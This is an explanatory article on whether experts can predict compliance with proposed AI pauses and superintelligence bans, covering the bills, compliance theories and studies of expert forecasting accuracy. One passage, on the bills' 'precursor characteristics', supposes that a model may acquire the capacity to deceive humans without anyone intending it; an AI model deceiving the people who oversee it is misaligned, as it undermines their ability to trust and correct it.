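# How well experts can predict compliance with drastic AI restrictions

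## What is being predicted, and for which AI restrictions

An AI restriction limits who may build, train or use artificial intelligence systems, or how capable those systems may become. A drastic restriction would make companies stop training their most capable models for a time, or permanently ban building systems that outperform people at almost everything. The case for such a measure depends partly on how dangerous the technology is and partly on whether companies would comply. If half the industry ignored a halt, the other half would fall behind and most of the danger would remain.

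Compliance, which health researchers call adherence, means doing what a binding rule requires. A compliance forecast is a prediction of how many of those bound by a rule will obey it, how fully, and for how long. People often make such forecasts without calling them that. At a panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models. Max Hodak, the founder of a brain-implant company, said a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin reported in *DealBook AGI panel* (2026). Hodak's objection seems to contain a forecast that people would go on training models unless they were watched very closely. But it has no number or date, so no later event could show whether it was right.

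### Pauses, bans and limits on use

A company trains an AI model by running huge amounts of data through specialised computers while software adjusts the model's internal numbers. The number of arithmetic operations used in training is a rough guide to how capable the model will be, and lawmakers like this measure because they can write it into a rule. The companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

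An AI pause is a temporary halt to training or deploying systems above a set level of capability or computing power. The best-known request for one is a 2023 open letter, which Sen. Sanders's office (2026) quoted in a draft bill. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have since asked for a worldwide halt, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has proposed a much smaller step, in which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according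 to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

Some pauses would apply to the construction of data centers. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would halt construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. Property developers and their contractors would have to comply. A half-built data center is hard to hide, much harder than a training run inside an existing one.

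An AI ban has no set end. In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London each presented a bill to prohibit superintelligence, which usually means AI that surpasses people at most mental work. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced theirs on 23 September. It would forbid building or deploying any system that beats human performance in most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reported that the same bill contains a pause. Work would stop at once on systems whose training took 10^25 operations or more, and could resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

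Small changes of wording alter what experts have to predict. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan from three weeks earlier, describes a ban on systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and on systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. This covers far more than a ban on systems that beat people in most domains, and a developer might easily comply with the narrower ban while breaching the wider one. The ban would apply to every "person or entity". Individuals would risk up to 20 years in prison, and firms would risk the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves the company.

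The British bill came from ControlAI, a campaigning non-profit, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented it on 8 September. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as a system able to seriously damage national security by neutralising or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft also covers ordinary research. Deliberate work to improve an AI system's skill at breaking into computers, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology would count as helping to develop superintelligence, as would work on automating AI research itself. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

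The British plan depends on compliance by more than just laboratories. Designated suppliers of computing power would have to keep a register of their customers, recording how much each one receives and, where known, what for. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspected offence. The prohibitions would also bind the Crown, so a government laboratory could not claim an exemption. They would not cover activity carried out wholly abroad.

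The remaining group whose behavior has to be predicted is other states. Both bills would oblige ministers or officials to seek an international agreement, and a draft treaty on superintelligence would bind governments directly. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory domestic pause unless an international agreement comes with it. Their objection is also a forecast of what foreign companies and governments would do during an American pause.

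Neither bill is close to becoming law. The American one faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely pass. The British government will not support this one, though it is exploring narrower measures, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Every forecast of compliance with these bills is therefore conditional on their passing. Congress would presumably pass a ban only after a great change of mood, perhaps after a disaster, and people who had just lived through a disaster might obey quite differently from the people researchers can study today.

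Limits on who may use AI involve a much larger and more varied group of people. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, a draft law from Sen. Blackburn's office, would give chatbot and companion services legal duties to protect children. Whether children stay away from what they should not use also depends on them and their parents. A forecaster has to predict whether the company will install an age check and, separately, how many fourteen-year-olds will get around it. Rules that stop a product before release, such as the federal approval requirement in the Sanders–Casar bill, would leave ordinary users with much less to disobey.

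### Four questions in one

Compliance has several measures that can vary separately, and one is how many people or companies obey. For a limit on users, this is a percentage of millions of people, which researchers can estimate from surveys or usage records. A cap on training runs may apply to only a dozen companies, too few for a percentage to be a good description of what happened.

Experts must also predict how fully each party will comply. A developer that halts a run just short of 10^25 operations complies with the wording of the American pause, but may then spend the money it saved on making smaller models more capable. Other provisions are harder to comply with fully because the developer does not completely control the result. The Sanders–Casar bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans, and a model can acquire that capacity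 without anyone intending it. The British draft partly allows for this. It makes reckless work an offence as well as deliberate work, and it requires ministers to create a scheme within six months under which developers could report accidental breaches without fear of prosecution.

The restrictions also differ in how long they would last. Amodei's proposed wait lasts three months at most, while the 2023 letter asked for at least six. The pause in the American bill ends when a department that does not yet exist is ready, which could take years, and the bans are meant to be permanent. Evidence that companies paused for one quarter is little help in predicting whether they would do so for a decade, with chips improving each year and no way to see what their rivals were doing.

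The last question is whether any single actor defects. Suppose that ten companies are able to build a forbidden system and that each has a 95% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Average compliance of 95% would be excellent for a speed limit or a tax, but here it leaves about a 40% chance of at least one breach. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and the true figure could be higher or lower. But supporters of a superintelligence ban generally hold that one such system would be enough for catastrophe. On that view, the average hardly matters, and they need a forecast of what the least willing company or state will do. The average matters much more for a limit on children's chatbot use, because a few evaders do little harm to that policy.

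### Restraint is not compliance

Voluntary restraint means holding back without being required to. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed its next model's pre-training, the first large stage of training, until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns. No law required the delay. The company chose its start and scope, and can end it at any time.

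*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Sanders's office, lists several older promises of restraint. Meta promised to "stop development" of systems it could not operate safely, OpenAI to "halt further development", and Anthropic, in 2023, to pause scaling or delay deployment if its models outpaced its safeguards. The senator's staff added that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up these promises, but they were arguing for a binding rule and wrote almost three months before Anthropic's delay became public. Casar objected more broadly that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

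Voluntary pauses and lapsed pledges are weak evidence of how firms would behave under a law. A company that stops when stopping does little harm to its business may fight an order to stop at a worse time. A company that lets a pledge lapse because its rivals made none might still obey a law that also binds those rivals and carries prison terms for directors.

### Whose forecasts count as expert

No established profession specialises in predicting compliance with AI rules, so "expert" covers four groups here. Behavioural scientists, mostly psychologists and economists, study what leads individuals to act, often by experiment. Policy specialists know how earlier rules fared and what inspectors can realistically find. Trained forecasters may know little about either subject, but they practise assigning probabilities to events and check how accurate they were. AI insiders, who work or have worked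 at the laboratories, know best what a company could hide and who inside it would object, but they also tend to have money or careers at stake.

In all four cases the word describes knowledge or practice and does not imply accuracy. Experts also make statements that are not forecasts. Cappelletti reported that several employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, called a ban on developing superintelligence "a positive change for the foreseeable future", which is a judgement about what the law should be. Such endorsements might suggest that some engineers would refuse forbidden work or report it, which the whistle-blowing protections in the British draft are meant to encourage. But people who sign public statements are not a representative sample of their colleagues.

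### How to score a forecast

In a hypothetical example, a country introduces four AI rules. Before they take effect, an expert predicts what share of those bound by each rule will comply. A year later, inspectors measure the actual shares. The expert's predictions are compared with a benchmark, which is a forecast made by a simple method that needs no expertise. Here the benchmark is 75% for every rule, because compliance with the country's earlier regulations averaged 75%.

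| Invented rule | Expert's forecast | Outcome | Expert's error (points) | Benchmark's error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers register large training runs | 70% | 95% | 25 | 20 |
| Developers halt runs above a limit | 50% | 80% | 30 | 5 |
| Researchers stop work on self-improving AI | 40% | 65% | 25 | 10 |
| Under-18s stay off companion chatbots | 10% | 40% | 30 | 35 |
| Average error | | | 27.5 | 17.5 |

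The expert's average error is 27.5 percentage points, much larger than the benchmark's, but the expert ranked the four rules in the right order. The correlation between the expert's forecasts and the outcomes is above 0.99, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step. The benchmark cannot rank the rules because its forecast is the same for all of them.

Which of the two a government should listen to depends on what it is deciding. If it can enforce only one rule and wants the one people will obey most, the expert is an excellent guide. If it plans to drop any rule that fewer than 60% will obey, the expert's forecasts would lead it to drop the halt on training runs, which 80% obeyed. An expert could just as easily rank the rules perfectly while making every forecast far too high. Adding 27.5 points to each of this expert's forecasts would reduce every error to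 2.5 points, but nobody can calculate that correction until some outcomes are known, and a rule without precedent has none.

For a yes-or-no question such as "will any developer secretly break the pause this year?", the forecast is a probability, and the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score rather than a percentage. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all the questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. A forecaster who gave a 20% chance of a secret breach scores 0.04 if there is none and 0.64 if there is one.

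When breaches are rare, this score barely distinguishes a forecaster who sees the risk from one who sees none. If a party secretly breaks one of ten separate agreements, a forecaster who put the risk at 10% each time scores 0.09, and one who was certain each time that nobody would cheat scores 0.10. Yet the second forecaster would have told a government that it needed no inspectors. Telling the two apart with any confidence would take a long record of comparable agreements, which doesn't exist for bans on superintelligence.

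## What theories of compliance say, and why they make prediction hard

A ban on superintelligence has no precedent, so forecasters cannot look up how often people obeyed such bans. They can instead reason from a theory of why people obey rules. The four most relevant theories attribute obedience to fear of punishment, respect for authority, practical limits on what people can do, and the example of others. All four are plausible, but applying any of them requires facts about AI developers that are hard to obtain before a rule takes effect.

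### Fear of punishment

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. A person breaks a rule if doing so has a higher expected utility than other uses of the same time and resources. (Utility is the economists' term for how much somebody values an outcome.) Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the chance of conviction, Y is what the offender gains, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U converts money into utility. For somebody who is indifferent to risk and would gain nothing by obeying, this reduces to a simple comparison: break the rule if the gain is larger than p × f, the chance of conviction times the penalty.

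New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026). The act penalizes developers for failing to publish a required document, failing to report a safety incident, or departing from their own safety framework, but not for training a powerful model. An amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

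Suppose a developer's framework calls for another week of safety tests, and releasing the model a week late would cost $30 million. If the developer skips the tests and is certain to be caught, it pays at most $1 million and still comes out at least $29 million ahead. If the chance of discovery is one in five, the expected fine is at most $200,000. The state would have to prove at least eleven violations for the fines to exceed the gain. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the attorney general announced a special AI enforcement unit in November. The unit should make discovery more likely, but even certain discovery deters a violation only when the gain is smaller than the fine. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion (Franzen, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, 2026), which works out to $1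 million about every 16 minutes.

Developers may well obey the act anyway, but the fine can hardly be the main reason. They might worry about their reputation or about losing customers, investors and government contracts, or their managers might think it wrong to break the law. Becker's model can include all of these motives. The punishment could include lost business, and a catch-all variable covers a person's willingness to do anything illegal. But a forecaster has to estimate these values beforehand, because values chosen afterwards can make the model fit any outcome.

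The proposed AI bans carry much heavier penalties. A fine of 10% of worldwide turnover, as in the British bill, would cost Anthropic about $3.3 billion at its 2026 rate of revenue. By itself, that fine would deter a violation worth $1 billion only if the chance of being caught were above roughly 31%, and nobody knows how likely a secret training run is to be detected. Prison is harder to treat as a business expense. Becker measured its cost as lost earnings plus the value a person places on lost freedom and consumption, so a sentence costs a highly paid executive more than it costs most offenders. But he noted that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict, which could offset the effect of a harsher punishment.

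Whether a ban should rely on more inspectors or longer prison sentences depends on how developers feel about risk. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly think the chance of conviction affects crime more than the size of the punishment does. In his model this is true only of offenders who like taking risks, while those who dislike risk respond more to severity. The few dozen founders of AI companies may be unusually fond of risk, in which case more inspectors would deter them better than longer sentences, but this is a guess.

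### Respect for authority

In *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyler (2006) concluded that people obey mainly because they believe in respecting legitimate authority, and much less because they fear punishment. On this view, New York's small fines would matter little if developers accepted the state's right to make the rule. Tyler advises lawmakers to make legal systems worthy of respect instead of trying to frighten people.

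Whether a company complies may depend on whether its staff think the ban is legitimate, because a large training run needs many of them to cooperate. Engineers who thought it legitimate could refuse to work on a secret run or report it, even if their directors had calculated that breaking the ban would benefit the company, while those who saw it as a political stunt might help hide the run. So a forecaster would want to know how the staff of perhaps a dozen companies would regard a law that does not exist yet. Their view would probably depend on how it passed. A ban that both American parties supported after long hearings might command much more respect than an identically worded one that narrowly passed in a panic. Engineers at a laboratory abroad might not accept the law's authority at all, even if American engineers did.

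Past compliance is an unreliable guide to whether people consider a law legitimate, because those who respect the law and those who fear punishment can behave the same way. If every developer files its safety documents on time, an observer cannot tell from the filings why developers complied. The difference shows when enforcement weakens, since those who obeyed out of fear then have less reason to continue. Researchers can ask people directly in surveys, but someone who obeys for fear of prison may tell the interviewer that the law is fair.

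### What people are able to do

Both accounts so far concern what people want to do. *The behaviour change wheel* (Michie, van Stralen and West, 2011) added two other conditions, capability and opportunity. In its model, COM-B, these interact with motivation to produce behaviour. Capability is a person's physical and psychological capacity for an activity, including knowledge and skills. Opportunity covers everything outside the person that makes the behaviour possible or prompts it. Motivation includes habits and emotions as well as deliberate choice. The idea came partly from the trio of means, opportunity and motive, which Michie and colleagues describe as a principle of American criminal law.

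A ban can work through coercion, restriction or both. Michie and colleagues define coercion as creating an expectation of punishment or cost, and restriction as using rules to reduce the opportunity for a behaviour. Their example of restriction is a prohibition on selling solvents to under-18s, who may want solvents as much as before but have fewer places to buy them. The threat of prison in the proposed AI bans is coercion. A rule that stopped suppliers from renting large amounts of computing power to unapproved customers would be restriction, and it could work even on developers who did not fear punishment or respect the authorities. Forecasters would then have to predict whether the suppliers would comply, rather than the developers.

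A developer's capability can also limit its compliance. If a model can acquire a banned capacity by accident, such as the capacity to deceive humans, COM-B suggests that some developers would breach the ban however much they wanted to comply, and that bigger fines would do little to prevent these breaches. Better testing methods might prevent more of them.

Past data can hide the importance of a condition that affects everyone about equally. Such a condition cannot explain the differences between people, however strongly it holds them all back. Michie and colleagues illustrate this with a study of family doctors, in which worry about harming the relationship with the patient accounted for significant variance in how often they advised smokers to quit. Reducing that worry might not have been enough, because the doctors were also short of time and got little emotional reward for giving the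 advice. Similarly, the leading AI developers can all get advanced chips today, so access to chips explains little about why some have been more cautious than others, though cutting it off might matter more than anything else in a ban.

COM-B is a tool for designing policies, and its original tests did not assess prediction. Two of its creators independently sorted the 24 parts of England's 2010 tobacco control strategy into the model's categories and agreed on 88% of the classifications, which is evidence that trained people can use the categories consistently. Michie and colleagues judged their framework by three criteria, and mentioned the ability to predict whether an intervention works only as a further criterion that someone could apply.

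### The example of others

A company might be willing to stop training if its rivals stop, and unwilling to stop alone. This is conditional compliance when a rule requires the halt, and conditional restraint when none does. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave the standard account of how such choices add up. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. If r(t) is the share of a group that has acted by time t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than x, then

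r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

The process continues until nobody else's threshold is met.

In a hypothetical group of five AI firms, Firm A will pause whatever the others do, B will pause once one other firm has, C once two have, D once three have and E once four have. A pauses, which leads B to pause, then C, D and E in turn, until all five have stopped. If B needed two others to pause first instead of one, only A would pause.

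| Firm | Others needed, original case | Pauses? | Others needed, B changed | Pauses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | Yes | 2 | No |
| C | 2 | Yes | 2 | No |
| D | 3 | Yes | 3 | No |
| E | 4 | Yes | 4 | No |

A pauses and no other firm joins, even though the average threshold has risen only from 2.0 to 2.2. An expert who knew the other four thresholds exactly but was wrong about B's by one would have predicted 100% participation when the outcome was 20%.

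The effect of an error depends on which firm the expert misjudges. In the original case, raising A's threshold by one means that nobody pauses. The same change to C's threshold leaves two firms pausing, to D's three, and to E's four. An expert who knew that one of the five thresholds was too low by one, but not which, could not rule out any result from zero to four firms pausing. This case is especially fragile because each firm pauses only when exactly as many others as it needs have already done so. With thresholds of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3, all five firms would pause even if any one of them needed one more firm to join it than the expert believed, so the same near-perfect knowledge would be enough for a good forecast.

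Granovetter's example was a crowd of 100 people with riot thresholds from 0 to 99. All of them riot, but if the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one person does. He found similar fragility when thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people rioted when the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was modest, but nearly 100 did once it passed about 12.2, even though the average threshold stayed the same.

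Real people are less exact than this, and *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulates what happens when they sometimes act against their thresholds. In groups of 100, these errors made the outcome more predictable. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, the share taking part varied between groups with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. When individuals had an average error rate of about 3%, every group eventually reached full participation, because someone would join early and bring the total up to the next person's threshold. In groups of ten, the standard deviation fell only from 27 points to 21, because the gaps between thresholds are wider and there are fewer people who might close them by chance. If these simulations are any guide, conditional behaviour among millions of chatbot users could be much easier to forecast than a pause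 by a dozen frontier developers.

Thresholds are very hard to measure before a restriction begins. Granovetter described a test in which David Dozier used the dates on which women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier worked out from 18 villages which characteristics went with early adoption, then predicted the results in the other five. His predictions were far better than ones that ignored thresholds when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when they explained less than half. The test was not quite a forecast, because Granovetter cautioned that nobody could have measured some of the characteristics before the period began. Anyone predicting how AI companies will respond also has no comparable earlier cases from which to estimate thresholds.

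Thresholds also depend on the situation. They may shift when the burden of complying changes or, if behavioural fatigue is real, when people tire of obeying a restriction. And the model assumes that people can see what others are doing. Granovetter pointed out that people whose thresholds have been met may still hold back if those who have acted keep quiet about it. So if a company halts a training run but outsiders cannot verify the halt, its rivals may not follow. Verification can therefore increase compliance by showing that others have complied, even if it catches no one cheating.

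### Opposite predictions for an AI ban

Suppose that nine of ten developers have obeyed a ban. In the basic threshold model, this makes the tenth more likely to obey. In Becker's model, it may make the tenth less likely to obey, because a company that breaks the ban alone could gain a whole market that it would otherwise have to share. Granovetter allowed for both effects. He imagined a cautious person who joins a riot when half the crowd has joined but leaves when the total passes 90%, for fear of official reprisals. A developer might likewise pause once most rivals had paused and resume once the last rival had paused. With such participants, the number complying may never settle, so a correct forecast of compliance could be wrong a few months later.

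On Becker's account, more surveillance should increase compliance by raising the chance of conviction. But it might also make the ban seem oppressive, especially if inspectors read researchers' messages or monitor their home computers. On Tyler's account, people who stop respecting a law lose their main reason to obey it. Hodak's remark that a training ban would mean a surveillance state points to this danger. The net effect could differ between groups. Close inspection of a few data centers might deter executives without troubling anyone else, while a search for every researcher with a powerful computer could alienate people who had no plan to break the law.

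The theories also disagree about how compliance changes over time. COM-B implies that most people will comply as long as a forbidden system requires a huge data center full of scarce chips, because they have no opportunity to build one. That compliance should fall as chips improve and training methods become cheaper, even if no one's attitude changes. If people instead comply because they think the ban is legitimate, cheaper chips alone give them no reason to stop. Ten years of compliance would fit either explanation, so a forecaster who credited legitimacy when people had only lacked the opportunity could predict another ten years of compliance just before the ban failed.

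Matching theories to actors can reduce these conflicts. Becker's comparison of gains and penalties seems to fit directors best, and Tyler's account seems to fit engineers. Limits on opportunity matter most for small groups without a data center, and thresholds matter most for companies and states that watch one another. But a forecast for the whole ban depends on all of these. If a breach needs willing directors, cooperative engineers and enough chips, the lack of any one can prevent it, and forecasters may not notice for years that they were wrong about which one was missing.

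### Forecasts that change or hide the outcome

A compliance forecast, unlike a weather forecast, can affect the outcome it predicts if the people concerned hear it. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* explains that Thomas Schelling, who developed related models at about the same time as Granovetter, found that they may have several equilibria, meaning outcomes that persist once a group reaches them. For example, suppose each of five firms is willing to pause only if it expects at least three of the others to do so. If a respected expert announces that nobody will pause and the firms believe it, none will, but if the expert announces that all five will pause and they believe that, all five will. Either forecast would get an excellent Brier score without showing that the expert knew anything about the firms.

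In practice a forecast would rarely be so powerful, because companies have their own information about rivals and may ignore outside experts. Still, a widely reported prediction that Chinese or American developers will cheat could make others less willing to stop, and the people who make such predictions sometimes want that result. A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If an expert says a company will cheat and the government responds by sending inspectors, the company may obey, and the forecast will be scored as wrong even though it was useful.

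Other forecasts are never scored because governments act on them. If officials shelve a rule because experts think it unenforceable, there will be no compliance to measure. Suppose experts call ten proposed rules enforceable and another ten unenforceable. The government adopts only the first ten, and people obey eight of them, so the experts appear to be right 80% of the time. But people might also have obeyed eight of the shelved rules. The experts' visible record would still be 80%, but they would have been right about only ten of the twenty rules, which is no better than tossing a coin.

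Excessive pessimism is therefore harder to discover than excessive optimism. Newspapers and auditors can investigate a rule that failed after experts endorsed it, but they have nothing to investigate if experts talked a government out of a rule that would have worked. Sometimes another country adopts the rejected rule and provides evidence, though its companies and citizens may differ in ways that determine whether people obey.

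## How well experts forecast the results of behavioural experiments

Nobody can check a forecast of compliance with a rule that was never introduced, but an experiment produces a result whatever experts expected. Researchers can describe a study to experts who have not seen the results, ask for numerical predictions, and compare these with what the participants did. Several teams have done this with hundreds of experts. Most of the experiments tried to encourage people to do something, such as work harder or get vaccinated, so they are only indirect evidence about bans. But they are the best available record of how well experts predict what people will do.

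### Pressing two keys for ten minutes

The most detailed test is DellaVigna and Pope's *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016), which recruited 9,861 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs. Each worker received $1 for a deliberately dull task, pressing the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, and scored a point for each pair. Each saw one of 18 randomly assigned versions of the instructions, which differed in essentially one paragraph. Some versions offered a bonus for every 100 points. Others sent the bonus to the Red Cross, delayed it, or told workers how other people had done.

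DellaVigna and Pope invited 314 academics, mostly economists and psychologists who study behaviour, to forecast the average score in 15 of the versions, and 208 gave complete answers. The academics knew the results of the other three versions, which paid no bonus, 1 cent and 10 cents per 100 points, so they had a good idea of how hard people work at this task and how much they respond to money. Five randomly chosen forecasters could win up to $1,000 each, depending on their accuracy.

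The average of the 208 forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual scores and missed them by 94 points on average, or about 5% of a typical score. Individual academics missed by about 8%, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Averaging the forecasts of just five academics was also a large improvement on using one academic's forecast.

Choosing the five most eminent academics would not have improved the forecasts further. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Academics with more citations did slightly worse, although the experts had expected their most cited colleagues to do best. Academics who had published on the subject of a treatment were no better at forecasting its effect, and 147 PhD students were at least as accurate as the academics.

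DellaVigna and Pope put the same questions to undergraduates, business students and 762 online workers. These groups predicted the scores less accurately than the academics did, and the online workers were the least accurate. But they were just as good at putting the treatments in order. The online workers' average forecast had a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, of 0.95 with the results, compared with 0.83 for the academics. Many online workers had misjudged how many points people score in ten minutes, which pushed all their forecasts up or down together. A government choosing between ways to enforce an age limit on chatbots might therefore learn as much from a cheap panel of ordinary users as from professors, though it would have more reason to ask the professors if it wanted to know what percentage of children would obey.

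### When the setting changes

Evidence about AI restrictions will nearly always come from another setting, such as a different industry, country or decade, so it matters whether experts can tell which differences between settings change people's behaviour. In a follow-up study, *Stability of Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2019) reran 15 of the treatments with nearly 10,000 new workers and varied the design. In some versions the workers coded conscription cards from the Second World War instead of pressing keys. They then asked 70 experts on behaviour or replication, of whom 55 replied, how closely the ranking of the treatments in one design would match the ranking in another.

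| Comparison | Experts' forecast of the rank correlation | Actual rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same experiment, three years later | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Workers of different gender, education or age | 0.73 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| American and Indian workers | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Pressing keys and coding cards | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Cards coded in ten minutes and extra cards coded voluntarily | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Extra cards, with and without a consent form | 0.78 | 0.84 |

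The experts predicted the comparison between countries and the change of task fairly accurately, but they wrongly expected men and women, and older and younger workers, to respond quite differently to the treatments. DellaVigna and Pope suspect that selective publication caused this error, because journals tend to publish only the studies that find a difference between groups.

The largest error had a different cause. The number of cards that people coded in ten minutes barely depended on what the researchers offered them, so the ranking of the treatments on that measure was mostly chance. Half the forecasters received figures that showed this but hardly changed their answers. Someone who ranks a dozen AI companies by how well each kept a single past pledge could easily make the same mistake, because one pledge per company is so little data that much of the ranking may be luck.

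DellaVigna and Pope found that a simple rule predicted the actual correlations extremely well, while the experts' forecasts were "not that informative". The rule was to assume that people everywhere would respond to the treatments in the same way and that the rankings would differ only by chance.

### Gyms, flu vaccinations and government letters

Experts might be better at forecasting behaviour they know from their work than an odd activity like pressing keys for a dollar. Many specialise in nudges, such as reminders or reworded letters, which change how a choice is presented without restricting people's options. A megastudy tests many such interventions at once on the same outcome. In 2021 Katherine Milkman and colleagues published a megastudy of 53 programmes to get members of an American gym chain to exercise more, and a year later they published another of 22 sets of text messages urging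 Walmart customers to get a flu vaccination. They collected expert forecasts for both.

Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, reanalysed these forecasts and a third set. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos had gathered the third set for 126 trials by two large American nudge units, which test nudges for government agencies. The forecasters were 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies for the gym study, 24 professors and graduate students for the flu study, and 237 behavioural scientists from universities, non-profits and government for the nudge-unit trials. Bowen compared their forecasts with a benchmark that predicted no effect for every intervention.

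| Study | Average forecast | Average result | Experts' squared error | Squared error of predicting no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym programmes (extra visits a week) | 2.5 | about 0.2 | 6.02 | 0.03 |
| Flu messages (extra vaccinations per 100 people) | 4.5 | 2.1 | 64.24 | 4.80 |
| Nudge units (percentage points) | 4.98 | 1.61 | 54.59 | 7.48 |

The practitioners expected the average gym programme to add two or three visits a week, but it added about one every six weeks, so their forecasts were roughly 15 times too high. They overestimated the effect of each of the 53 programmes. The average forecast was about twice the actual result for the flu messages and about three times the result for the nudge units.

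Behavioural scientists may have overestimated the effects partly because of what they read. According to Bowen, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academic publications overstate the effect of nudges about sixfold. Six times the nudge units' average result would be nearly 10 percentage points, and the experts forecast about 5, so they may well have halved the published results when they needed to divide them by six. Running trials themselves seemed to help a little. Scientists who had run more than five overestimated the average effect by 2.2 points, which was less than beginners did, though the difference could be chance.

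The overestimate also limits what a government can gain by consulting more experts, because averaging forecasts cancels out errors that differ from person to person but not an error that everybody shares. In the gym study the shared overestimate was 2.32 visits. Its square, 5.4, makes up most of the experts' squared error of 6.0, so asking a thousand practitioners instead of 90 would have achieved almost nothing. In the flu study the shared part was only 5.8 out of 64, so averaging would have helped a great deal. But even an average that removed all the other error would have been slightly worse than predicting no effect, which had a squared error of 4.8. The equivalent figures for the nudge units are 11.4 for the average and 7.5 for predicting no effect. The flu and nudge-unit estimates are imprecise, so those two comparisons could have been reversed, but the gap in the gym study is far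 too wide for that.

### Experts against simple rules

Bowen's other two studies had more complicated benchmarks. In one, the key-pressing experiment, the simple model assumed that workers care only about how much money they expect to earn, and it drew straight lines between the three results that the economists had also seen. It did at least as well as the typical economist. The economists overestimated several psychological effects. For example, they thought that delaying payment by two weeks would lower scores by 71 points, but it lowered them by 25.

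The last study asked 76 psychologists how likely each of 44 published psychology findings was to hold up when other researchers repeated the experiment. On average they said 54%, but the results suggest the true figure was about 32%. Their Brier score was 0.31, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. A statistical model based on the size of the original effects scored 0.23, but Bowen admits this comparison is unfair because the model used results the psychologists could not have known.

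A total of 640 behavioural scientists took part in the five studies, and they did not clearly beat the simple models in any of them. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a single expert's estimate of how many people will obey a rule. It is less of a problem for anyone who relies on a panel, because Bowen scored forecasters individually. In the key-pressing experiment, the academics' average forecast was much more accurate than most of their individual forecasts, so the panel might have done better against the simple model.

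Predicting no effect also doesn't help a government choose between two policies, but expert forecasts can. *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds* used 9,295 forecasts that 863 academic experts made about field experiments in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States, on matters such as job training, psychotherapy and Covid-19 vaccination. It reports that a single expert picked the more effective of two policies 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The average forecast of 30 experts picked it 86% of the time.

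### Experts against the public

A recent German study seems to contradict Bowen. Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 3,133 adults whether the government should spend more on schools. They told one group that it currently spends €7,300 per pupil a year, let a second group click to find out, and gave a third no information. They then asked 127 economics professors and 1,024 other members of the public to predict what share of each group would want higher spending, and the professors' predictions were much more accurate.

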